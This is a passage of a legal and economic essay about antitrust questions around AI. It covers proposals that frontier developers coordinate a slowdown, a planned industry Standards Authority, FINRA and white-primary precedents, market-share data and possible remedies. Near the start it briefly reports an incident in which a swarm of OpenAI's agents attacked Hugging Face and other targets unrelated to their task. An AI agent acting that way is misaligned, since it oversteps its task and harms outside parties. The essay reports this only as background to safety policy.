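Hassabis's proposal combined testing with the power to coordinate a slowdown. Competition law treats the two very differently, and the argument over a slowdown has affected how people see the Authority.

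On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. His plan had three steps:

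1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said this did not mean halting training. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported a slowdown.

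He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He saw coordination as appealing partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes sense as a safety argument, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But a cartel works the same way, since each member can hold back only because the others have promised to do so.

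Critics focused on who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere also sells models, which gives Gomez a commercial interest in the dispute but does not invalidate his question.

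On 18 September, consumers filed a lawsuit over the alleged coordination, which will be difficult to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a claim under Section 1 needs facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just companies behaving alike. Amodei's essay and the public support for it show that several chief executives liked the same idea, but not that anyone promised to delay a model. Private messages that fixed release dates or capability limits would be far stronger evidence, as would a finished model that a company held back only after hearing that its competitors would do the same. Google and Anthropic both introduced new frontier models in the next two months, which makes a slowdown harder to prove.

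If there was an agreement, safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument and held that a defendant may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on how to test models could be lawful, because buyers can compare products better when the tests are the same, but agreeing to release models more slowly looks much more like the engineers' ban.

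### Asking for an exemption

Congress could change this by statute, and two senators had already tried. On 13 July, the day before Hassabis published his proposal, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). It would have protected two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

- sharing information or assistance about serious AI security risks, such as help with biological weapons, loss of control or theft by a foreign adversary
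- coordinating to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if the companies first notified the Attorney General in writing

A company that relied on the exemption would have had to prove good faith and show that it had no other substantial purpose. That is a demanding condition, but the exemption required notice to the Attorney General, not the Attorney General's agreement that the delay was necessary. The amendment also said it did not permit boycotts, price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it attached that limit only to sharing information. Read literally, the limit did not cover coordinated delay, which is more likely than information sharing to keep a competitor's product off the market.

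Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the defence bill. On 23 July, Banks and Schiff also introduced a separate bill. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and says it prohibits boycotts. Google supported the bill, partly because it would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks.

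AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration replied that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. President Trump had already dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". The two objections are separate, because someone who takes the dangers seriously can still think that the leading companies should not decide together how fast everyone moves.

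Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes charge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. Existing law may well be enough for the Authority. A 2004 statute already requires courts to judge standard-setting by standards bodies under the rule of reason, and it limits damages against a body to the actual loss if the body notifies the government. The statute doesn't protect the companies that take part. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, but neither the statute nor the letter would cover an agreement to slow down.

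### The case for a shared test, and who pays for it

Common tests would keep each developer from choosing the tests its own model passes, and would let people compare results. Customers alone also won't demand enough safety, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid harms people who never bought it. The leading developers employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, so a body that excluded them would probably write worse standards.

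A certificate could even help a newcomer. A hospital that has never heard of a developer might trust an independent auditor's report on it, just as buyers trusted the gas association's seal. Without a common standard, the developer would have to answer a separate questionnaire from each hospital.

Testing has large fixed costs, which weigh most heavily on small developers. Suppose it costs $6 million to prepare a model for assessment and get it through, and each developer releases three models a year. The annual bill of $18 million would be 0.18% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 30% for a start-up with $60 million. The Authority could charge the start-up a lower fee, but much of the cost would be the start-up's own staff and computing.

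The criteria could matter even more than the cost. Suppose the start-up releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the Authority requires every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours. The rule is neutral, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can comply by switching off an API. But neither the start-up nor any other open-weight developer could comply, because they can't retrieve copies that are already on other people's computers.

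Yet the rule has a real safety purpose, since a model that nobody can recall is more dangerous if it has a serious flaw. An outsider could learn more from the rule's scope. The rule would be much easier to defend if it applied only to models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests than if it applied to every model above a certain size. It would also help to know whether the Authority had considered other safeguards, such as longer testing before an open release.

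### FINRA's legal position

The founders have taken FINRA as their model. Congress authorised self-regulation by brokers in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Most brokers have to join, but the SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can review penalties and refusals of membership. By statute, FINRA's rules may not burden competition more than the purposes of securities law require.

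A leading case on state action is *Desiderio v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1999), in which a woman who wanted to work as a broker objected to a mandatory form that sent employment disputes to arbitration. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the association, FINRA's predecessor, was not a state actor. The association was a private corporation that received no government funding, and the government did not appoint its directors.

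This is hard to square with *Nixon v. Condon*, in which Justice Cardozo looked at where a committee's power came from, not who paid for it or appointed its members. Federal law gives FINRA's decision to expel a broker much of its force, as Texas law did for the party committee's decision to exclude Black voters. But the government had not required the arbitration rule in *Desiderio*, and the court gave that considerable weight.

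Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, had more success with a different argument. FINRA had ordered it to stop certain practices, then accused it of violating the order thousands of times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine argued, among other things, that Congress could not give a private body that much power.

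In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Alpine was likely to win on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Otherwise, an expelled broker could be out of business before any government official had looked at its case. The court let FINRA's own proceeding continue, though a partly dissenting judge would have stopped that too. The ruling was preliminary and did not hold that FINRA as a whole is unconstitutional.

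Alpine's delegation argument concerns whether Congress may give FINRA its power, so it does not depend on FINRA being a state actor. A company can therefore lose on state action and still stop a private body from making the final decision.

### Three versions of the Authority

The Authority's legal position would depend mostly on how others use its certificates. The table applies the main cases to a refusal to certify the open-weight start-up.

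| | Purely private | Relied on by buyers, insurers or clouds | Written into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith v. Allwright* | No state law requires or uses the certificate | Private customers give the certificate its effect | The argument from delegation applies, but the start-up also needs a right that the refusal violates |
| *Terry v. Adams* | The Authority does not choose public officials | Same, even if the certificate settles who can compete | Same |
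| *Radiant Burners* | Weak claim, since nobody refuses to deal | Strong claim if competitors agree to refuse uncertified models | Depends on how far the statute displaces antitrust law |
| FINRA cases | Little relevance, since federal law gives the Authority no power | Same | Probably no state action, but government may have to review a refusal before it takes effect |

If the certificate is purely private and customers ignore it, the start-up has lost very little and has almost no claim. It might point out that the White House told the companies to agree on standards. But under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), encouragement counts only if it is significant enough for the law to treat the private decision as the government's own. The White House asked for standards of some kind but did not ask anyone to turn away this start-up.

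Suppose that hospitals buy only certified models, insurers won't cover uncertified ones, and cloud companies won't host them. The start-up is still free to sell its model to anyone, but in practice nobody can buy it. This version is the most like Fort Bend County in its effects, because the Jaybirds' endorsement had no legal force there but usually decided who won. *Terry* still would not help the start-up, because the ruling does not reach beyond elections.

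Antitrust law would be much more useful, and the start-up's chances would depend on how the refusals came about. Section 1 would not apply if each hospital and insurer decided for itself that the certificate was worth having. The Authority's founders would be in a weaker position if its bylaws required members to refuse uncertified models. Google runs a large cloud business, so such a bylaw would make it refuse service to a competitor under an agreement with two other competitors. The gas distributors in *Radiant Burners* allegedly did much the same when they refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

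Safety is a plausible reason for the bylaw, so under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the start-up would not win automatically. The outcome would depend partly on whether the Authority had tested the start-up's model for actual danger, whether the founders' own models had met every criterion, and, under *Allied Tube*, whether the Authority had stopped the founders from biasing the result.

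If a federal agency were the customer, the start-up could challenge the agency's decision to buy only certified models, because that would be a government decision even though the Authority's refusal was not.

Amodei himself now wants legislation. In an earlier essay, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and suggested regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If a government agency decided which models passed, it would have to obey the Constitution, and nobody would need to argue about whether its decisions were state action.

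If Congress instead banned the sale of any frontier model without the Authority's certificate, the Authority's refusal would have the force of law, like the Texas committee's resolution in *Condon*. But the start-up would have to rely on a more general right than the Fifteenth Amendment's, such as the right to fair procedure. It would probably also lose on state action if the court followed *Desiderio*.

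*Alpine* would support the start-up's best constitutional argument, that a private body run by its competitors can't have unreviewed power to shut it out of the market. Even this argument is uncertain, because Alpine was already in business and faced expulsion, while the start-up might be seeking its first certificate. A court might consider losing an existing business worse than having to wait to start one.

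In 2020 Congress let a private body write safety rules for horse racing under FTC supervision. The Fifth Circuit struck this down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules on its own initiative. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the amended law. Supervision may therefore be inadequate if an agency can only comment on the Authority's standards.

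A state could also adopt the certificate, for example by accepting audits only from firms that the Authority had approved. The Authority might then claim the state's immunity from antitrust law. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied that immunity to a state board that had told teeth-whitening businesses to close, because most of its members were practising dentists, many of whom sold teeth whitening, and the state did not actively supervise their decision. A body run by three AI developers would need at least as much supervision as the dental board did.

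### Designing a body that excludes fewer competitors

The 2004 statute on standards bodies protects only those with open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus decisions. These requirements are sensible starting points for the Authority, though each needs some detail to work.

Open membership would let small and open-weight developers, hospitals and other buyers help write the rules, but it would also let companies pack a vote, as the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*. The Authority could avoid this by giving each group, such as large developers, small developers and customers, a fixed share of the votes, so that no group could pass a standard alone. Fees should rise with revenue.

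The standards body should publish its criteria and pass marks before it tests anyone, and give written reasons when a model fails. It can't publish the test questions, because developers would train on them, as the experiment with Arena's prompts showed. Instead, an outside reviewer could check that every developer faced questions of the same difficulty. Where possible, the criteria should specify a result, such as a limit on how often a model gives usable help with a weapon, and let developers decide how to achieve it.

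Appeals should go to people who don't work for a competitor of the developer concerned. Appeals also need a deadline, because a start-up could run out of money before winning a year-long appeal. The founders would have to write these rules into the bylaws, since after *Northwest*, antitrust law would not generally require them. A developer already selling a model should normally be able to keep selling it until the appeal is over, unless there is evidence of immediate danger.

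FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and the Authority's could too. The public seats would need to exclude people who own shares in a founder or sit on the board of an affiliated foundation. Even without votes, the founders would have influence over outside directors if they could cut the Authority's budget after an unwelcome decision. A levy set by formula for five years would reduce that risk.

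Government supervision would give an excluded developer the most protection, because an agency could overrule a refusal or rewrite an unfair standard. But it would require a statute, and the White House has so far preferred to let the companies act first. An agency could also misuse its power. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials may try to punish a developer they disagree with, so the law should let developers challenge the agency's decisions in court. Congress would also have to be careful about who appoints the directors. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation that the government creates by special law to serve its own purposes is bound by the Constitution if the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If the Authority met that test, a rejected developer would have constitutional rights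 against it, which the developer would not have against the private body the three companies are planning.

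## Where the comparison with the white primary holds and where it fails

The white primary cases help identify the stage at which a gatekeeper can shut a company out of an AI market, but they are much less helpful for deciding whether the gatekeeper has done anything wrong. The table applies the five premises of the original argument to the disputes over WhatsApp, model access, compute, Chatbot Arena and the planned Standards Authority.

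| | 1. Does one stage settle the outcome? | 2. Does a private body control entry? | 3. Do its rules shut some out? | 4. Is the later stage open to all? | 5. Should law examine the stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Partly. It matters most to assistants few people have heard of. | Yes. Meta alone sets the terms. | Yes. They bar general-purpose assistants. | Yes. Anyone can offer an assistant elsewhere. | Yes in Europe, where Meta is probably dominant. The US case is weaker. |
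| Model access | Rarely. Several developers sell comparable models. | Partly. Each developer controls only its own model. | Yes. Contracts forbid some competing uses. | Yes. A company may sell whatever it can still build. | Not usually. The answer changes if one developer pulls far ahead or several agree on a ban. |
| Compute | Yes for training a frontier model, less so for smaller ones. | Partly. Nvidia dominates chips, but many clouds rent them out. | Partly. Queues and minimum orders do it without naming rivals. | Yes. Nobody needs a chip maker's permission to sell a model. | Yes for mergers and tying. Ordinary queues are harder to challenge. |
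| Chatbot Arena | No. A low rank prevents no sale. | Partly. Arena controls its own leaderboard, but others exist. | No. They favour developers with many variants. | Yes. Buyers can ignore the rank. | Mainly to require disclosure. |
| Standards Authority | Not yet. It would if buyers, insurers and clouds insisted on a certificate. | Yes, if it launches. Three competitors are planning it. | Unknown. It has published no criteria. | Yes, unless a statute required the certificate. | Yes, once the certificate matters, because competitors would write the test. |

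### The answers that matter most

The fourth premise holds in every row, but it is a weak argument because any company that a supplier turns away is still free to sell to the public, whether the supplier makes chips or flour. The premise mattered in Texas because officials used it as their defence.

The cases differ more on the first premise. For WhatsApp, the best evidence would be the share of an assistant's new users who found it there. If a small assistant got 80% of its new users that way, Meta's ban put it in much the same position as a candidate who had lost the Democratic primary, but if it got only 5%, the ban was a nuisance. The ban's effect could differ for every company Meta excluded, whereas the Texas primary was decisive for every candidate for state office.

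Compute fits the first premise best, since nobody can train a frontier model without a great many chips. But the exclusion comes mostly from price and waiting time. The closest Texas parallel is therefore the poll tax, which kept out people who couldn't pay, rather than the party's whites-only resolution.

The Standards Authority is the case whose design most resembles the Texas party's, because companies that already lead the market would write the conditions for entering it. It is also the case with the least evidence, since nobody has failed its test and a hospital can't yet demand its certificate.

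The comparison also helps in assessing rules that change after a challenge, as Meta's did, because it draws attention to who is still excluded. Woods argues that large platforms "scramble relatively settled notions of public and private", which also fairly describes what the Texas party did.

### How dominant are the leading developers?

The Democratic Party was clearly dominant in Texas, where it won every governor's race from 1900 to 1940. The lead among AI developers changes much faster. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), whose index combines nine tests, scored Anthropic's best model at 58, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. Google then briefly took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60.

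Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google was third with 61 points, one behind OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

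Other rankings differ a little. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI joint first in October, with Google close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. So three developers lead, and which one is ahead depends on the month and the test.

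Market shares vary even more. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how businesses divide their spending on model APIs. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which does best on this measure. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) counts how many US business customers of Ramp, a payments company, were paying each developer in October. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey of 162 firms' main platforms for building AI agents.

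| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business API spending (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of Ramp's business customers paying the company (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| Share of firms using it as their main agent platform (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Anthropic's share is five times as high on the first measure as on the third, and only the first puts it above the 50% at which European courts usually presume dominance. If the market were defined as business spending on APIs, and if the European figures were similar to Menlo's, Anthropic would have to justify refusing to supply a competitor. But Menlo's estimate for Anthropic was 40% a year earlier, and Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in the same period, so an authority would want to know whether Anthropic can keep its share before treating it like the Texas Democrats.

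### Can a company go somewhere else?

Many business customers already use more than one developer. Kharazian reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers pay for some AI service. Since 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, at least 28.6% must pay both, which is almost two-thirds of Anthropic's customers in the data. A company that already has a second account is much less vulnerable if one developer drops it.

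Open-weight models give excluded rivals another option, because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far back one has to go to find a public proprietary model with the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months, though Mozilla campaigns for open-source software.

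The gap was wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures compare only public models, and Raschka points out that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

An average lag of three months also hides large differences between tasks. In October, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on one test of work in a computer terminal, more than any other model. On a similar test of scientific research, it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's best model. A company that sells a general tool for running software could probably replace Claude with Kimi, but a company that sells a research assistant to laboratories would find it much harder.

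Consumers switch easily between AI providers. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments by 174 million people to study who pays for AI in the United States. The major providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, and switching rose when a developer released an important new model. Egan and colleagues expect easy substitution to keep prices down unless the models become much more different in quality. A developer that kept a far better model for its own products would create such a difference and leave consumers without a close substitute.

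A consumer can switch chatbots in minutes, but a business may have built its software around one developer's tools. This may explain why Bologa reports that regulators regard switching costs as high, while Egan and colleagues find them low. Marshall's survey fits this explanation, since 69% of the firms that used OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. A firm that has built its agents on one platform presumably has more to rewrite if it leaves, though the survey did not measure how much.

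Bologa also quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who warn that market power in AI could raise prices and lower the wages of displaced workers. Prices were still falling in late 2026. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, fell 21% in a month.

The case for worry is stronger in the products built on top of the models. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on the leading developers' own coding tools rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on independent toolmakers' products grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. The independent toolmakers' share of the market therefore fell from about 78% to 29%. The developers may simply have made better tools. It would help to compare independent toolmakers that kept full access to the models with those that lost some of it.

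Of the markets in the table, European messaging has one gatekeeper. Advanced chips have one dominant supplier, with partial substitutes from AMD and Google. Cloud computing, frontier models and public rankings each have several important companies. Certification has no gatekeeper yet, but a successful Authority would probably become the only one, because a common standard loses much of its value if it has competitors.

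### Voters had a right that companies lack

The white primary denied citizens a constitutional right because of their race. L. A. Nixon could sue for damages without showing that his vote would have changed the result, because turning him away was itself the wrong. No company has a comparable right to a place in a market. An excluded company has to point to a statute or contract that forbids the exclusion, and under competition law it usually has to show that customers are likely to be harmed too.

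Competition law and the Fifteenth Amendment differ in what counts as a violation. If Meta removed one of ten equally popular assistants from WhatsApp, a competition authority might find little harm, since users would still have nine. The Texas party would have violated the Fifteenth Amendment even if it had refused only one Black voter because of race and admitted all the others.

The harm also differs in kind. A company that loses access to a model loses money, and its owners can start another business. Black Texans lost their say over the sheriff, the school board and the judges who would hear their lawsuits, but still had to live under those officials. Anyone who uses the white primary in an argument about AI should acknowledge this difference, because otherwise the comparison implies that the companies have suffered the same kind of injury.

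### Rival parties and the ballot

Most companies in the AI disputes are excluded competitors, so they are more like a small party that can't get its candidates onto the ballot than like an excluded voter. The Supreme Court has decided many ballot-access cases, and they are less favorable to outsiders than *Smith* or *Terry*.

In *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for the outsider and put George Wallace on Ohio's ballot. Ohio required a new party to collect signatures equal to 15% of the votes in the last election for governor, or about 433,000, while the Democrats and Republicans could keep their places by winning 10% of the vote. Wallace's party collected more than 450,000 signatures but missed an early deadline. Justice Black wrote that there was no reason for two parties to keep "a permanent monopoly".

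In *Munro v. Socialist Workers Party* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a Washington State rule that let minor-party candidates into the primary but kept them off the November ballot unless they won 1% of the primary vote for that office. The Socialist Workers' candidate for the Senate got 596 votes out of more than 680,000, or about 0.09%. Justice Byron White held that the state could demand a modest show of support without waiting for a crowded ballot to confuse voters.

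*Timmons v. Twin Cities Area New Party* (1997) went further. The New Party wanted to nominate a Minnesota legislator who was already the Democratic candidate, and he agreed, but state law allowed a candidate to appear on the ballot for only one party. The Court upheld the law and accepted that reasonable election rules may in practice favour the two big parties. Cain defends the result, doubting that a system with more parties is necessarily more democratic. Cain also thinks dissenters inside a major party deserve as much protection as a minor party.

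A court might use these cases to judge an AI certificate. The certificate would resemble Ohio's signature rule if the founders could meet its requirements without effort and a newcomer could meet them only at enormous cost. A modest test that every developer had to pass would be more like Washington's 1% rule, even if most small developers failed it. But the Socialist Workers could compete in the primary before the state removed them, while a company that can't rent chips or buy access to a model may never get to show customers what it could make.

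In all three cases, though, a state legislature had written the rule, so nobody had to prove state action. The ballot cases therefore match the excluded company's position but not that of the company excluding it. They would apply best if Congress made the Authority's certificate compulsory, and even then only as a model, because they protect voters and parties rather than companies.

### Safety as a reason

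In *Smith*, the Court did not need to weigh the party's reasons for excluding Black voters, because no reason could have justified the rule. But safety could justify excluding a rival's AI model. A cloud company that refuses to host a competitor's model because the model helps people attack power grids may be doing what the public would want.

A court or regulator therefore has to examine the facts behind each refusal, which takes time and expertise. The white primary cases offer one useful method. S. E. Allwright admitted any white citizen without question, which showed that his real test was race. An investigator could likewise check whether the cloud company hosts models of its own that fail the safety test it applies to others. If it does, safety is probably not the reason for the refusal.

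The method will not settle every case. A company may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that it handles a dangerous model more carefully than its competitors would. If it is right, applying the rule to everyone, including itself, would deprive the public of a useful product. But an outside evaluator could check the claim, and a gatekeeper that refuses the check has a weaker case for being trusted.

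### A warning about legal analogies

There seems to be no established literature comparing the white primary with AI markets, although Issacharoff and Pildes compared it with markets in general. Lawyers have more experience using analogies for social media, but those analogies have not worked well.

Dickinson (2024), in *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, describes how courts tried to decide whether Texas and Florida could make social media companies carry posts the companies disliked. One precedent let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. Another let California require a shopping mall to admit students handing out pamphlets. A federal appeals court in Atlanta compared platforms to the parade, while one in New Orleans compared them to the mall. Dickinson argues that platforms share some features with each but are more complicated than either.

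He objects that choosing between the two leaves out the most important question, which is why the government may force one owner to admit outsiders but not another. He also points out that a platform does many things, so a single analogy is unlikely to fit all of them. He wants courts to write new rules for the new problem, though he admits this is difficult.

Both objections apply here. Without the state and the constitutional right, all that remains of *Smith* is good advice about where to look. A chip queue, a leaderboard and a messaging app also differ from one another at least as much as a parade differs from a mall. Someone who decides that "AI gatekeeping" is or isn't like the white primary has probably not examined each market.

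Dickinson's warning is less of a problem for Issacharoff and Pildes, who did not ask anyone to treat a company as a state.

### Thirty years and eight months

Thirty years passed between the Texas statute of 1923 and *Terry*. The European Commission acted less than eight months after Meta announced its ban. The table lists the steps in each period.

| Exclusion | Decision against it | Time | Where it applied |
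|---|---|---|---|
| Texas statute, May 1923 | *Herndon*, March 1927 | Almost 4 years | Texas |
| Texas committee power, June 1927 | *Condon*, May 1932 | Almost 5 years | Texas |
| Party convention's resolution, May 1932 | *Smith*, April 1944 | Almost 12 years | In principle, every state with a similar primary |
| Jaybird vote (lawsuit filed March 1950) | *Terry*, May 1953 | 3 years | One county, but also a national precedent |
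| Meta's ban, 15 October 2025 | Italian order, 24 December 2025 | 70 days | Italy |
| Meta's ban, 15 October 2025 | Commission order, 9 June 2026 | 237 days | European Economic Area |
| Meta's fee, 4 March 2026 | The same Commission order | 97 days | European Economic Area |

Most of Texas's delay came from changing the rule after each defeat, because each new rule required a new lawsuit. The Commission, by contrast, dealt with Meta's fee within the case it had already opened, and it could act before a final ruling.

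An American court can issue a preliminary injunction just as quickly, but it normally requires evidence that the plaintiff is likely to win. A rival refused access to a model would rarely have that evidence, for the same reasons that its claim is weak.

The Commission's order came faster than the ruling in *Smith* but has a narrower reach. *Smith* interpreted the Constitution, so no legislature could repeal it, and lawyers used it against primaries in other states. The order covers one company in one region, for about three years at most.

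Even 237 days is a long time in this industry, about two and a half times the 93 days that separated the best open-weight model from the frontier. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. A start-up waiting for the Commission could have lost its users, its funding and any product worth offering before it regained access.

### What each remedy would cost

Duties to provide access help an excluded company most directly. They work best where the gatekeeper has earlier terms to restore, as Meta did. Otherwise someone has to set a price. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to develop, and the developer sells $3 billion of access that costs $500 million to serve. If all the buyers were competitors entitled to pay only the cost of serving them, the developer would never recover its $2 billion.

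A duty to sell to everyone at the published price avoids that problem. The developer could still escape the duty by closing its API, which would hurt every customer, not just its rivals. This risk is greater for a developer that earns most of its money from its own apps.

In the United States, developers would probably cite *Moody* against any access duty. *First Amendment Inversion* (2026) describes the political reversal behind that case, in which Republican-led Texas and Florida tried to limit the strong speech rights for private hosts that conservatives had generally defended.

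A less burdensome remedy is to require gatekeepers to give notice and reasons and to allow an appeal. A developer could still write "because you compete with us", but that would put its motive on record, where an antitrust lawyer could use it. The main drawback is delay in urgent cases. A customer copying a model through distillation could use 30 days' notice to copy faster, so the rule would need to let a developer suspend access first and explain afterwards when it had evidence of copying or danger.

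Appeals matter more for certification than for model access, because a developer refused one API can often buy access to another, while one that fails the only accepted safety test has no alternative. The main cost would be paying independent experts to hear the appeals.

Structural separation forbids the owner of a bottleneck from competing in the markets that depend on it. Meta would have to give up either WhatsApp or its assistant. Separation removes the motive for excluding rivals, so nobody has to watch for slow repairs or biased rankings. But it is slow and hard to reverse. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company did not split up until 1984.

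For model developers, separation would probably do more harm than good now. Anthropic and OpenAI learn how to improve their models partly by selling coding tools and assistants, and customers can choose between at least three leading developers. The case for separation is stronger for Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The two companies are still separate, so blocking the deal would be far less disruptive than breaking them up after they had combined their engineers and software.

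Governments can also pay for alternatives instead of regulating the gatekeeper. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the model, its data and its code. A company can use such a model without anyone's permission, but it may have to accept weaker performance, and the public has to keep paying for new versions as the leading models improve.

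Public compute is also expensive. Paying for the $13 million training run in the earlier example for 100 start-ups would cost $1.3 billion. An agency would still have to choose the start-ups, and it could choose badly or for political reasons. Unlike Nvidia or a private cloud company, though, the agency would be a government body, so an applicant it rejected because of race or political opinion could challenge the decision under the Constitution.
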